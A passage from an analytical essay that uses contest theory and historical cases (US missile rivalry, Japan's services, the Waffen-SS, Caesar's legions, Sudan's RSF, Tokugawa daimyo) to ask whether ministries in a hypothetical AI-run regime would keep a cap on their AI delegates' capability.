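Most ministries would probably meet this condition, since few organisations value next year's budget at only two thirds of this year's. But a minister who has a 40% chance of dismissal each year, and doesn't care what happens to the ministry afterwards, behaves as if δ were at most 0.6, below the required two thirds. Where ministers are replaced that often, they would break the cap even though their ministries would be better off keeping it.

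Patience also isn't enough, because if each ministry expects the other to upgrade every year, both will upgrade, however much they value the future. They need some way to settle on restraint. The experiments give this some support, since people who could talk to each other usually did so. People who met the same opponents repeatedly without talking spent somewhat less than people who kept changing opponents, but Sheremeta found the difference wasn't statistically significant. The centre might not entirely welcome such cooperation, because ministries that trust each other to hold back on upgrades could also agree to cover up each other's failures.

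Restraint of this kind collapses if upgrades stay hidden for long enough, because a ministry can't retaliate against a breach it doesn't know about. In the simple example, Transport would notice at once, since its budget would drop from 45 to 30. But real budgets change for many reasons, and Energy could attribute its gain to a mild winter. If Transport needs k years to find out, Energy gets its extra 10 for k years, and the condition for restraint becomes δᵏ ≥ 2/3. With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint survives a three-year delay but not a four-year one.

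The race also returns if the losing ministry is abolished. Suppose the centre announces that after this year's review it will abolish one of the two ministries and give the survivor the full 90 every year from then on. Each ministry's chance of survival equals its share of total capability. With a discount factor of 0.9, surviving is worth 900. Upgrading alone raises a ministry's chance of survival from one half to two thirds, and matching a rival's upgrade raises it from one third to one half. In both cases the upgrade costs 5 and adds 150 in expected value. Even if detection were certain, a fine of 45 wouldn't deter either ministry. The threat of retaliation wouldn't either, because the two never compete again.

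A ruler who purges the least successful ministry every few years would thus be working hard against his own cap.

### Harder and softer delegates

A stronger delegate helps a ministry directly by doing better work. It might also help by leading the other ministry to give up. Economists use the term *strategic delegation* for choosing an agent whose goals or abilities differ from one's own because of how rivals will react. John Vickers brought the idea into the study of firms in 1985.

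Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, asked what owners should tell their managers to do when each firm has a rival. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 40 per unit and sell it at a price of 100 minus their total output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units and earns 400. If one owner instead pays his manager partly for sales and chooses the most profitable bonus, that manager makes 30 units. The other manager knows about the bonus and cuts output to 15, because producing more would depress the price too far. The first firm then earns 450 and the second 225. But the second owner can also offer a bonus, and when both owners choose their bonuses this way, each firm makes 24 units and earns only 288.

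Competition between firms that choose quantities resembles the upgrade game, because each owner wants a more aggressive manager and both owners lose when both hire one. The pattern reverses if the firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. Each owner then wants a manager who keeps prices high, since the rival will respond by raising its own price. Sklivas (1987) also found that delegation makes firms more competitive when they choose quantities and more collusive when they choose prices.

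An aggressive delegate works as a threat only if the other side backs down when it sees one. In a Tullock contest between equals, neither side changes its spending much when the other becomes slightly keener to win, but once one side is clearly keener, the other cuts back. *A Model of Strategic Delegation in Contests between Groups* (Brandauer and Englmaier, 2006) uses this to explain why a radical representative may face a moderate one. In its model, two groups each appoint someone who decides how much of the group's money to spend on winning. The group that cares more tends to send a radical, and the other group sends a moderate to avoid wasting money on a fight it will probably lose. Total spending is generally lower than if the groups had fought for themselves.

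For example, suppose Transport values a prize at 90, but Energy's delegate fights as if the prize were worth 180. If Transport's delegate fights for the true value, it spends 20 to win a third of the prize, worth 30, which leaves 10. Transport would do better with a delegate that fights as if the prize were worth only 60. That delegate would spend 11.25 to win a quarter of the prize, worth 22.5, which would leave 11.25.

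A delegate can be mild and still highly able. Brandauer and Englmaier mention a 1997 model by Baik and Kim in which rivals could hire agents of different ability and never hired anyone less able than themselves. Transport may thus want a delegate that stops spending sooner, but it would still want that delegate to be as able as possible. The cap limits ability, so results about mild delegates give the centre little reason to think the cap will hold.

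Both sides can be better off when their agents are less motivated than they are. *Contests with Bilateral Delegation* (Baik and Kim, 2014) studies two players who must each hire someone to compete for them, as people do when they hire lawyers. Each player promises their agent a share of the prize for winning, and neither agent knows what the other's contract says. If the players value the prize equally, both promise a third of it. With a prize of 90, each agent competes for 30 and spends only 7.5. Each player can then expect 30 on average, compared with 22.5 if the players had competed in person.

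*In Defense of Lawyers* (Wärneryd, 2000) reached a similar conclusion about agents whose effort nobody can observe. Both players prefer a rule that forces everyone to use such agents, but the rule has to be compulsory because each player would gain by fighting in person against the other's agent. In the example with a prize of 90, if Transport's agent spends 7.5 and Energy fights in person, Energy can spend about 18.5 and expect to keep about 45.5, instead of the 30 it would expect to keep by using an agent too.

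A capability cap works much like a rule that everyone must use a lawyer who makes only a limited effort. Both ministries benefit when both obey it, but each would like to be exempt. The lawyers in these models hold back on their own because they supply all the effort and get only part of the prize. An AI delegate that does exactly what its ministry wants has no such reason to hold back, so only the cap restrains it. If AI delegates were somewhat reluctant too, that would help the centre here, though it would probably cause trouble elsewhere.

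Secrecy removes one motive for an upgrade but not the other. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners gain an advantage because the rival manager knows about the sales bonus and reacts to it. A ministry that hides its upgrade can't use it to make rivals back down, but it still has a better delegate, and that alone is worth 10 in the two-ministry game.

### Conflict inside the ministries

Energy and Transport each have their own departments, which also compete. *Distributional conflict in organizations* (Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd, 2007) found that extra layers of government can reduce fighting.

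Suppose four offices, for power stations, the grid, railways and roads, compete directly for a budget of 90. By Tullock's formula, they spend three quarters of it, or 67.5, on competing. If the first two offices are instead grouped in an energy ministry and the other two in a transport ministry, the ministries compete for shares of the budget, and then the offices in each ministry compete for what it has won. Each ministry gets 45 and its two offices waste half of that, so competition within the ministries wastes 45 in total. Competition between the ministries wastes another 11.25. The total waste is 56.25, less than the 67.5 when all four offices compete directly.

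Ministries spend little on fighting each other because their offices can free ride. If the grid office pays for a better case to the centre, the power stations office shares the extra money without paying. Both offices will also waste part of that money fighting over it later, so neither has much reason to compete for it. A shared ministry delegate might have the same problem, with each office hoping that another will pay for the upgrade and risk punishment.

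This depends on who fights for the ministry. Inderst and colleagues get much the same result for a university dean who has to share the faculty's money with other professors. But suppose a minister wants a large budget for its own sake, as in Niskanen's model, and values each unit of it as highly as his own money. By the same formulas, two such ministers spend 45 fighting each other and their offices waste another 45 internally, which uses up the entire budget. In that case, the extra layer makes matters worse. Inderst and colleagues describe another exception for corrupt organisations, where superiors personally profit from the lobbying below them through bribes or expensive dinners. Such a boss has good reason to fight for a bigger budget, because his subordinates will pay more to get it.

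Dessein and Holden (2021), in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, suggest a more drastic response. In their model, people enjoy making decisions for its own sake. A stronger taste for power favours smaller organisations, and it can be best to remove the top layer altogether. A singleton can't do that, because without its top layer it would no longer be a singleton, so it has to manage power-hungry ministers within one organisation.

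The ministries' relative strength also matters. Inderst and colleagues argue that equally strong divisions are likely to waste more than unequal ones. They compare this with Che and Gale's work on campaign spending limits, which narrow the gap between political candidates, so the weaker ones lobby harder and total spending can rise. This is consistent with laboratory contests, where weaker players tend to give up when they face a much stronger one. A uniform capability cap works like a spending limit. It keeps Transport's delegate level with Energy's, which gives Transport a reason to keep competing in every way the cap doesn't cover. If the centre instead let Energy have a much better delegate, Transport might stop competing, but Energy would then be far stronger than the other ministries.

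## Did rivalry between armed services of one state break agreed limits?

In the 1950s the United States government tried to limit which missiles its Army, Navy and Air Force could each have. The services shared one budget and answered to a president and a defense secretary who could overrule them. Their situation resembled that of ministries under a cap on their AI delegates' capability, except that the United States also faced a foreign rival, the Soviet Union.

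### Dividing the work

In 1947 a new law put the services under a secretary of defense, and President Truman issued an order giving the Army the land, the Navy the sea and the Air Force the air. The secretary was weak at first because each service still ran its own department. At a conference in Key West, Florida, in March 1948, the service chiefs agreed that strategic bombing belonged to the Air Force, while the Navy could keep the aircraft it needed for naval campaigns. The Navy still feared an Air Force monopoly on atomic weapons, so at a second conference that August the chiefs added that having the main responsibility for a mission did not shut out the other services.

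Missiles did not clearly belong to any one service under this scheme because, as Michael Armacost notes in *The Politics of Weapons Innovation* (1969), a guided missile had some characteristics of an aeroplane and some of artillery. By 1948 the services had 35 different missiles in development. During a review that began in late 1949, the Air Force accused the other two services of illegally working on surface-to-surface missiles with ranges over 500 miles (Neufeld 1990). It proposed that each service develop only one missile in each category for which it was responsible, which would have cut the national programme to 13 missiles. The services agreed on only two minor points, neither of which settled who should build what.

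In March 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee that included the heads of the services, finally agreed that the Army could develop missiles that extended or replaced artillery, and the Air Force could develop those that extended or replaced its aircraft. The agreement didn't mention range, so the Army could justify almost any missile as long-range artillery. It interpreted the rule in its own favour and planned three kinds of missile, the largest of which was to reach between 150 and 750 miles.

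In January 1953 the Army also asked for permission to buy the Navy's Regulus, a missile with a range of 500 miles. The Navy's chief supported the request, but the Air Force's chief said that such a weapon could in no sense count as an extension of artillery. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson referred the request to his director of guided missiles, who refused it because Regulus was still in development. The refusal did not settle whether the Army could have a 500-mile missile once one was ready.

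The chiefs tried again in 1954. The new agreement let the Army use missiles against "tactical targets" within its zone of combat operations, but defined neither term. Deveraux (2021), in *Whose Role Is It Anyway?*, blames the vagueness largely on the need for consensus. General Maxwell Taylor, who joined the Joint Chiefs in 1955, later complained that one dissenting chief could delay a decision for long periods, so the chiefs tended to avoid controversial issues. When rivals write their own limits, the wording is likely to be vaguest where they disagree most. A centre that asked the energy and transport ministries to draft the cap on their own AI delegates could expect similarly vague wording.

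### Thor and Jupiter

President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, wanted to spend less on defence and rely more on nuclear weapons. Armacost thought that the service with the most advanced technology could expect a larger share of the money. This put the Army at a disadvantage, as its conventional forces were being cut.

In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian warned of a Soviet surprise attack and recommended an intermediate-range ballistic missile, which came to mean one that could fly about 1,500 miles. Wernher von Braun led a strong team of rocket engineers at the Army's Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. The Army's stated requirement was still for a range of no more than 750 miles, but in June he proposed a missile that could fly 1,000 miles, and a month later one that could fly 1,500.

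General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief until that June, had preferred to extend the range of its existing Redstone missile to 500 miles. Armacost suggested that Ridgway may have known a project is easier to sell as a change to an old one, and may also have wanted to avoid a fight with the Air Force. Taylor, his successor, sought the longer range.

The Defense Department was considering five possible programmes, none of them the Army's. In November 1955 it recommended only two. The Air Force would build Thor, and the Army and Navy would build Jupiter together. The Navy wanted a missile it could launch from ships but had no approved programme of its own. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy*, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, teamed up with the Army to make the cost more palatable, which helped secure money from Congress. The Army also needed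 the Navy, because the official case for its land-based version was that engineers would have to test a ship's missile on land first, so the country could get an alternative to Thor with few changes.

The partnership didn't last long. The Army used liquid fuel, which was dangerous on a submarine, and could accept a much longer missile than the Navy could. In April 1956 Wilson let the Navy study solid fuel, and in November Burke argued for a separate missile, which became Polaris. The Navy then left Jupiter. The two approved programmes had become three, but nobody had broken a rule, because the Navy had joined an approved programme and then asked for its own.

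Eisenhower had approved the original plan "with some qualms", and in March 1956 he questioned why the Army needed a 1,500-mile missile when it had no means of seeing what it was hitting. In April he asked Taylor directly. Taylor said Jupiter drew on the Army's experience with Redstone, but admitted that "the Army had no clear proposals for using it at this time", and asked the president not to exclude the Army.

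Taylor's answer is probably the best evidence that rivalry played a part. If the Army had started with a military problem, its chief should have been able to say what the missile was for. Instead, the Army had the engineers and a chance to compete, and hoped to find a use later. Deveraux adds that both services assumed whichever finished first would have the better claim to operate the weapon.

### The 200-mile limit

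In August 1956 the Air Force's civilian head, Donald Quarles, asked Wilson to limit the Army's missiles to a range of 200 miles. The chiefs couldn't agree, so they sent Wilson four separate statements. In November he ruled that the Air Force alone would operate land-based intermediate-range missiles, and that the Army was not to plan "at this time" for any missile with a range beyond 200 miles. He reasoned that the Army's combat zone reached no more than 100 miles past the front line, so a 200-mile missile could hit anything in it from well behind the Army's own lines.

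This cap was much better than its predecessors because it set a numerical limit and came from someone who didn't need the rivals' consent. It also worked, at least for Jupiter. The Army kept developing the missile, knowing it would have to hand it over to the Air Force.

But the range limit lasted less than a year. In the summer of 1957 the Army asked to put solid fuel in Redstone, which would give it a range of 400 to 500 miles. This was roughly what Ridgway had wanted, and the Army again presented it as an improvement to an existing weapon. Eisenhower thought the idea sensible, and on 12 August he told defence officials that no service should feel bound by a rigid range limit. Wilson soon left office, and on 14 October the president and the new secretary, Neil McElroy, agreed to let the Army go ahead. The resulting missile, Pershing, had about twice the range the limit had allowed, and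 the Army deployed it in West Germany in the 1960s.

By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. But Eisenhower had taken the Army's side in August, nine days before the first successful Soviet test of an intercontinental missile, so neither event could have prompted his decision. The Army had a plausible argument about keeping its launchers safely behind the front, the change looked cheap, and the one official committed to the limit was about to retire.

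The Army reinterpreted the agreements of 1950 and 1954 and then asked for an exemption from the 1956 ruling, but none of these steps involved a secret weapon. It would have had trouble hiding a missile because it needed contractors, test flights and money from Congress. The American case therefore shows that agreed limits can fail when a service interprets them in its own favour or successfully requests an exemption, but it provides almost no evidence about secret upgrades.

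### Waste or a better weapon?

Critics of the competition stress that the services duplicated each other's work. In 1957, according to figures Deveraux cites, missiles and nuclear weapons took nearly half of the Army's research and development budget, while new vehicles got 4.5% and artillery 4.3%. Some of this money went into a missile the Army would never operate. The public quarrel also damaged the Army's relations with the Air Force, which soldiers depended on for transport and air support.

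The duplicated missile the services quarrelled over took up a small share of the defence budget. In November 1955 the Defense Department expected to spend $269 million on both intermediate-range missile programmes in 1957, about 0.7% of a planned defence budget of $38.5 billion. The larger waste, if there was any, came from the many other missiles that resembled each other.

Others think the rivalry brought the country some benefit. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1961 that rivalry among the services helped civilians control them, because officers who are busy fighting each other are less likely to unite against civilian leaders. Rivals also have good reason to point out each other's weaknesses. In 1948 the retiring head of the Navy, Admiral Chester Nimitz, publicly criticised the Air Force's dependence on forward bases. Two years later a research group working for the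 Joint Chiefs confirmed many of the Navy's concerns and estimated that 30–50% of the bombers would be lost in an attack on the Soviet Union, but it didn't accept the Navy's broader claim that strategic bombing was overrated. So the Navy's criticism was useful, but the government needed a less partisan group to assess it.

Polaris, the US Navy's submarine-launched missile, is the favourite example of those who defend competition between services. Harvey Sapolsky, in his history of the programme, and Owen Coté, in his doctoral thesis, both credit rivalry with the Air Force for pushing the Navy towards this new kind of weapon. A submarine hidden in the ocean was much harder to destroy than a bomber on a runway. The first version entered service in 1960, three years ahead of the original schedule.

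Rivalry was not the only cause. Killian's panel had already recommended a missile at sea, and many submarine officers were unenthusiastic about it. Still, the Air Force's record strengthens the case that rivalry mattered. The chiefs had given the Air Force responsibility for long-range missiles in 1950, but it was mostly interested in aircraft. *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States* (Bair, 2003) reports that Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile, received $26.2 million between 1951 and 1954, while two winged missiles that looked more like aircraft received $226 million and $248 million. The push for ballistic missiles came mainly from civilians. A unit with a secure claim to a technology may be slow to develop it, especially if the technology threatens work that the unit's staff enjoy.

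The Navy's success also left little new money for its other programmes. Burke argued that Polaris was a national programme and should be funded from outside the Navy's budget. The Defense Department gave it top priority but took the money from the Navy anyway. The Naval History and Heritage Command calculates that Polaris absorbed 97% of the growth in the Navy's budget between fiscal years 1956 and 1961. The Navy cancelled two other missiles and a seaplane, and the active fleet shrank from 967 ships in July 1957 to 812 three years later, though Polaris was not the only cause. An energy ministry that won permission for a better delegate but got no extra money might likewise put off grid repairs to pay for it.

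By 1960 the Navy was arguing that 45 missile submarines would meet nearly all of the country's need for nuclear deterrence, which would have made the Air Force's missiles and bombers largely unnecessary. The government rejected this idea as too risky, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and set up a joint staff to choose targets for both services. A unit that has just got past a limit on its own weapons may start asking the centre to limit other units' weapons.

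### Settling for a share

The services did not always compete this hard. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, took over many decisions that the services had made themselves. *Adapting to Flexible Response, 1960-1968* (Poole, 2013) describes how authority over major weapons and their funding moved to the secretary's office despite strong opposition from the services. Sapolsky has argued that this taught them to present a united front to civilians. For decades after the Vietnam War, each service's share of the budget changed little from year to year, and the services had less to gain from trying to take each other's missions.

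The services stopped fighting over weapons even though the Soviet Union had far more missiles than in 1957. This suggests that an outside enemy was not enough to make them fight. The change fits better with the contest models, in which a rival has less reason to upgrade when upgrading will not win it a larger share.

But stable budget shares may not be enough. Truman's budgets of the late 1940s split the money roughly in thirds, yet in 1949 the Navy and Air Force still fought bitterly in public over whether aircraft carriers or bombers should deliver atomic weapons. Perhaps the services didn't expect the even split to last. The later calm may also have had other causes. McNamara and his successors had more power than Forrestal or Wilson, and by the late 1960s it was clear which service operated which missiles.

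Sapolsky regards the calm as a loss, because civilians hear less about a bad programme when no rival service has reason to criticise it. The centre of a singleton would face the same trade-off. If it guaranteed Energy and Transport stable budgets, they might stop racing to improve their delegates, but they might also stop reporting each other's breaches.

### Japan's army and navy

The Imperial Japanese Army and Navy duplicated much more than missiles. Each had its own air force, with its own aircraft and designers. They had different companies build the same German aircraft engine under licence. Both used 7.7 mm machine guns, but many of the Army's couldn't fire the Navy's cartridges. Both funded atomic bomb research during the Second World War, the Army through the physicist Yoshio Nishina in Tokyo and the Navy through Bunsaku Arakatsu in Kyoto. The Army also built its own transport submarines,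 partly because it doubted that the Navy would keep its island garrisons supplied.

Hardly anyone could stop the two services, because both answered directly to the emperor, who rarely settled their disputes. From 1936 only a serving officer could be army or navy minister, so either service could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister and refusing to name another. The government created a Ministry of Munitions in 1943 to unify aircraft production, but the two services kept quarrelling inside it. Early in 1944 the navy, which was facing the American fleet, demanded a larger share of the aircraft and got about half.

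This case shows how far rivalry can go when the centre exerts little control. It is weaker evidence about caps, because neither service was breaking an agreed limit when it designed its own aeroplane. It does suggest that an even split doesn't prevent duplication, because each service got about half of the aircraft and still wanted its own kind.

Japan's Army and Navy had long prepared for different wars, the Army mainly against Russia and the Navy mainly against the United States. They went on competing for metal and engineers even when Japan was plainly losing to the Americans, by then their common enemy.

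### The Waffen-SS

Heinrich Himmler's SS began as a Nazi party guard and built up a military branch, the Waffen-SS. The regular armed forces, the Wehrmacht, controlled conscription in Germany. Their high command divided recruits among the army, navy and air force, and limited the SS to a quota of volunteers.

Gottlob Berger, the head of SS recruitment, spent much of the war getting around the quota. The historian George Stein described his methods in *The Waffen SS* (1966). Himmler already controlled the police and the concentration camp guards, so the SS could form field divisions from them without drawing on the quota. Berger also recruited ethnic Germans in countries such as Romania, and other foreigners whom the Wehrmacht had no power to conscript. Within Germany he accepted more volunteers than the quota allowed, which led to long disputes with the military offices that had to release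 them.

Berger used both loopholes and open defiance. Hitler then relaxed the rule, letting the SS draft young men from the compulsory Labour Service for two new divisions formed in early 1943. Kershaw describes how Hitler often approved bold schemes after they had begun. The Waffen-SS grew from somewhat over 100,000 men in the spring of 1940 to nearly 600,000 by the middle of 1944.

This appears to be the clearest breach of a numerical limit in any of the three countries, but the quota mostly protected the army's supply of men, and Hitler had little reason to defend it. He valued the Waffen-SS as a politically reliable force that could keep order at home. A cap is fragile when the ruler sympathises with the unit breaking it. In the singleton case, the centre wants the cap for its own protection, so it should defend the cap more vigorously than Hitler defended the Wehrmacht's quota.

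### How much was the enemy's doing?

The main weakness of these cases is that all three states faced powerful enemies. Without the Soviet Union, Killian's panel would have had no surprise attack to warn about, and the United States would hardly have needed a 1,500-mile missile. Foreign enemies also explain much of the scale of the buildup. Bair notes that the United States originally planned for 20 to 30 intercontinental missiles but eventually had closer to 1,000, and he attributes the increase largely to what the Soviets showed they could do in 1957. Some of that growth had begun earlier, since Air Force planners already wanted 120 missiles in 1956. Similarly, the Waffen-SS grew fastest after Germany's huge losses on the eastern front.

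Rivalry between the services explains who built what better than the enemy does. Thor could have met any American need for a land-based intermediate-range missile. The Soviet threat does not explain why the Army would build another one with twice the range it had said it needed and no plan for using it. An outside enemy also does not explain why Berger poached German volunteers from the army, since a man who joined the SS instead added nothing to Germany's total strength.

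Duplicate missile programs do not by themselves prove rivalry between services. The Air Force developed a second intercontinental missile, Titan, alongside Atlas, with no other service involved. Neufeld reports that Trevor Gardner, the Air Force official who championed these missiles, defended parallel development as insurance against failure and a way to gain time. A frightened government might sensibly pay for two missiles even if its services were not rivals. The breaches of jurisdiction are better evidence of rivalry, because a government that wants insurance can order a second missile from the service already responsible for that type.

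Rivalry between the services had produced the second missile, but fear of the Soviets saved it from cancellation when the government was close to choosing one. In July 1957, with the budget tight, Wilson suspended production plans for both Thor and Jupiter while a committee studied which to keep. After Sputnik, the Defense Department ordered four squadrons of each, all to be operated by the Air Force, which protested that this wasted time and money. McElroy refused to change the decision, mainly for political reasons. Both missiles were out of service by 1963.

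The centre of a single AI-run regime would have no foreign rival to alarm it, as Sputnik alarmed the United States, so it might find it easier to cancel the weaker of two programmes or refuse an exemption. But the Army won its exemption from the 200-mile limit with a practical argument about where to put its launchers and a promise that the change would cost little. An energy ministry could argue for an exemption in the same way, based on the needs of its grid.

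## Did limits on subordinates hold where no outside power threatened?

The American, German and Japanese armed services could all cite powerful enemies when they asked for more. Rome in the first century BC, Sudan after 2013 and England in the fifteenth century had less to fear from abroad, and Japan between 1615 and 1853 faced almost no outside threat. In all four, a ruler or ruling body tried to limit the forces that powerful subordinates could keep. Armed followers are a fair analogy for AI delegates because they made a subordinate both more useful and more dangerous to the central government.

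### Caesar's extra legions

A Roman governor received his province and his troops from the Senate or a popular assembly. In 59 BC a law gave Julius Caesar northern Italy and Illyricum, across the Adriatic, for five years, with three legions of about 5,000 men each at full strength. The Senate added what is now southern France and a fourth legion. Custom let governors levy more men in an emergency, so the grant was not a strict limit. But Roman law forbade a governor to start a war without authorization, which should have left him little use for a larger army.

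Caesar raised two more legions in 58 BC and another two in 57 on his own authority, according to an editor's note on Attalus, a website of ancient texts. Going by the list in Livius' *Caesar's legions*, he had eleven of his own by 52 and another on loan from Pompey, his ally and later his rival.

Caesar openly mentioned the new legions in his published account of the war. The Senate could have refused to pay them, but it voted the money, probably early in 56. The orator Cicero, who had supported the grant, said afterwards that Caesar could have kept his army going on plunder, and that his own support had been more for the sake of Caesar's dignity than because of any need. *The Life of Julius Caesar*, by Suetonius, reports that the Senate once ordered an inquiry into the state of Gaul and that some senators wanted to hand Caesar over to the enemy. But Caesar kept winning, and the Senate voted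 him more days of public thanksgiving than anyone before him.

Plunder gave Caesar an income that the Senate did not control. Suetonius writes that Caesar paid for some legions himself, including one made up of Gauls. An energy ministry would be in a similar position if it sold electricity on the side and spent the proceeds on its AI delegate.

The threat from the Gauls explains part of the growth. Cicero called Gaul the chief danger to Rome, but he also said that Rome's other possessions were free even from the suspicion of war. Earlier generals, he said, had been content to drive the Gauls back. Caesar chose to conquer them, and Suetonius accuses him of seizing every pretext for a fight.

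An army brought Caesar wealth, fame and protection from his opponents at home. It also kept him level with Pompey, who held Spain and Africa and received 1,000 talents a year from the treasury for his armies there, according to Plutarch (text on Perseids). In 50 BC the Senate asked each man for one legion to fight the Parthians in the east. Pompey offered the one he had lent to Caesar, so Caesar lost two. Caesar's enemies were talking of prosecuting him once he gave up his army. When the Senate ordered him the following January to give it up by a fixed date, he invaded Italy instead.

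After that, Romans raised armies against other Romans. Livius lists fourteen legions that Caesar raised in the summer of 49 BC alone. His heir Octavian had more than sixty legions after defeating Mark Antony at Actium in 31 BC, according to an estimate in H. M. D. Parker's *The Roman Legions* (1928), quoted in the forum discussion *did the roman republic really have 60 legions* (2022). The total is rough. Parker's highest figure for Octavian's side, 45 legions, comes from Appian's *Civil Wars* and describes 36 BC, five years before Actium. Many of the legions were also probably below full strength.

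Octavian, soon renamed Augustus, cut the army to 28 legions. In his account of his career, published in translation by Fordham University, he says that about 500,000 citizens had sworn the military oath to him and that he settled or sent home over 300,000 of them. Discharging soldiers was expensive because they expected land or money when they left. Appian describes a mutiny in 36 BC at which Octavian handed out crowns and purple robes. An officer, Ofilius, shouted that these were toys for boys. Ofilius disappeared the next day, but Octavian still had to discharge 20,000 men.

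Augustus also set a clearer limit than the Senate ever had. Dio records in *Roman History, 53.15* that no governor could raise soldiers without a Senate vote or an order from the emperor. Governors now drew a salary. Augustus kept the stronger provinces for himself, arguing in part that they could start a serious revolt, and returned the weaker ones to the Senate. Later in his reign the state promised ordinary legionaries 12,000 sesterces after twenty years' service, so they depended less on their general for a reward.

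This limit largely held for almost a century. Then in AD 68 Galba, a governor in Spain, raised a legion and claimed the throne, and Rome had four emperors within the next year and a half. Foreign danger was much the same in Augustus's time as in Caesar's, but a single man now commanded most of the legions and paid all of them. The Senate had commanded none directly, and its leading members were themselves the rivals.

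### Sudan's second army

Omar al-Bashir seized power in Sudan in a 1989 military coup and had good reason to fear another. In 2013 his government formed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) out of militias that had fought rebels in the western region of Darfur, and put them under the intelligence service instead of the army. The RSF served partly as a counterweight force, an armed body that a ruler builds up to balance another within the same state. It began with about 5,000 to 6,000 men, and by 2023 common estimates put it at around 100,000.

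No law seems to have capped the RSF's size, so the limit was the chain of command. A 2017 act made the force part of the armed forces but put it under the president, Bashir, who could in principle have controlled its growth. He had little wish to do so while it protected him from the generals. In April 2019, after months of protests, the army and the RSF removed him together. That summer the army's chief, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who now led the country, struck out an article of the act that tied the RSF to the army. This loosened the limit on a force whose support he needed at the time but which later became his enemy.

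The RSF, like Caesar, had its own income. Its commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, controlled gold mines and earned Gulf money by sending fighters to Yemen. allAfrica's *Sudan Timeline October-December 2025* also mentions interests in livestock, banking and construction.

In December 2022 both generals signed an agreement with civilian politicians that would have merged the RSF into the army. The army wanted the merger done in about two years, and the RSF wanted ten. Fighting broke out in Khartoum, the capital, on 15 April 2023. *Sudanese army inflicts heavy losses on paramilitary RSF, makes battlefield gains* (Abdelrheem and Demir, 2026) traces the war to the disagreement over the merger. *Sudan's army and RSF claim separate victories in Kordofan and Blue Nile* (The National, 2026) calls the war essentially a struggle for power between the two forces.

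The army recovered Khartoum in 2025, but that October the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last major city in Darfur. This could divide the country, since the RSF already ran a parallel administration from the city of Nyala, according to TRT World's *Sudan's RSF claims full control of Al Fasher as clashes rage*. The war has since turned against the RSF. The army began an offensive in July 2026, and by mid-November it was within about 60 km of Al Nuhud, an important RSF-held city, according to The National's *Al Burhan's forces push towards RSF stronghold* (2026). An analyst told the newspaper that defections by RSF commanders were weakening the group. The war has killed at least 59,000 people and displaced about 14 million. Fighting continued at the end of November, when the army claimed to have destroyed 150 combat vehicles on three fronts in a week, according to its statement in allAfrica's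 *Sudan* (2026).

Other armed groups have fought alongside the army. *Ο ηγέτης των Σουδανών παραστρατιωτικών απειλεί με ανεξέλεγκτη δράση των μαχητών του*, from the Greek outlet Newsbeast, reports that the leaders of two of them stood beside Burhan when he visited a recaptured town in July. One of these leaders, Abu Aqla Kaykal, had fought for the RSF until 2024. If the army wins, it may have to work out how to absorb these groups too.

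Foreign backers make Sudan a weaker example of internal rivalry. According to allAfrica, Egypt and Turkey have given the army political support, Iran gave it military aid for a time, and observers and media have repeatedly accused the United Arab Emirates of arming the RSF, which it denies. Without outside money and weapons, the RSF might never have grown large enough to fight the army, and the war might have been much shorter. But no foreign country was threatening to conquer Sudan when Bashir created the RSF, and the generals quarreled over who would command whom once it was integrated into the army. The case is therefore reasonable evidence of a motive for rivalry, but it is poor evidence of how far rivalry would go in a single AI-run regime, where a ministry would have no foreign backer.

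Sudan also differs from the two-ministry example, in which each ministry breaks a cap that the centre wants to keep, because Bashir wanted a stronger RSF. A centre that feared its energy ministry might likewise let the transport ministry have a better AI delegate as a counterweight. Statistical studies of counterweight forces are better evidence than one war of whether rulers gain from this.

### The shogun and his lords

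Tokugawa Ieyasu won control of Japan in 1600 and destroyed his last major rivals in 1615. His family then ruled as shoguns, or military rulers, over about 260 regional lords, the *daimyo*. The lords governed their own domains and kept their own soldiers. Several of the strongest, including the lords of Satsuma and Chōshū in the west, had fought against Ieyasu and had little reason to be loyal to his heirs.

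The shogunate limited what each lord could build. In 1615 it ordered the lords to keep only one castle each, banned new ones and required permission for repairs. Kikkawa Hiroie had to dismantle Iwakuni Castle, which he had finished in 1608. The shogunate had also confiscated large ships from the western lords in 1609, and in 1635 it banned ships that could carry more than 500 *koku* of rice, or about 75 tonnes, though it soon exempted merchant ships. A *koku* was about 180 litres, roughly what one person ate in a year, and the Japanese used it to measure a lord's income.

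Another rule of 1635 made most lords spend alternate years in Edo, now Tokyo, where the shogun could watch them. Their wives and heirs had to live there permanently as hostages. Guards at barriers on the main roads looked for guns going towards Edo and women leaving it, since either might mean a lord was preparing to revolt. The shogunate also sent inspectors through the domains. Keeping several residences and travelling with a large retinue often made up at least half of a lord's cash spending, which left less for soldiers.

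Fukushima Masanori repaired his castle at Hiroshima after a flood without proper permission, and then pulled down less of the new work than the shogunate demanded. In 1619 the shogun took away his domain of 498,000 koku and gave him one of 45,000, a loss of about 91%. Fukushima had been one of the most formidable generals in Japan, but he gave up the castle without a fight. His breach was also impossible to hide, because castle walls are so large.

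No lord went to war with the shogunate from 1615 until the 1860s. Force probably explains only part of this. The 1615 code appealed to warriors' sense of honour, and some accounts attribute much of the peace to that appeal because the shogunate could not have enforced every clause directly.

The lords also had little to gain from a stronger army. A lord's income came from his own land, and the shogunate didn't redistribute land each year to whoever had the best soldiers. If a lord had attacked a neighbour, the shogun and the other lords would have defeated him. The lands of the shogun and his direct vassals made up about a quarter of the country, while the richest lord, Maeda of Kaga, had land rated at about a million koku of rice a year, out of a national total of more than 25 million.

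Rivalry did lead lords to break one Tokugawa limit. They competed for prestige by travelling to Edo with ever larger processions, and the shogunate repeatedly told them to bring fewer people. A rule of 1721 allowed a lord with over 200,000 koku of rice about 450 people, but the Maeda lords often travelled with 2,000 or more. The shogunate seems to have put up with this, presumably because a lord who spent his money on porters was no threat.

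### Did Japan give up guns?

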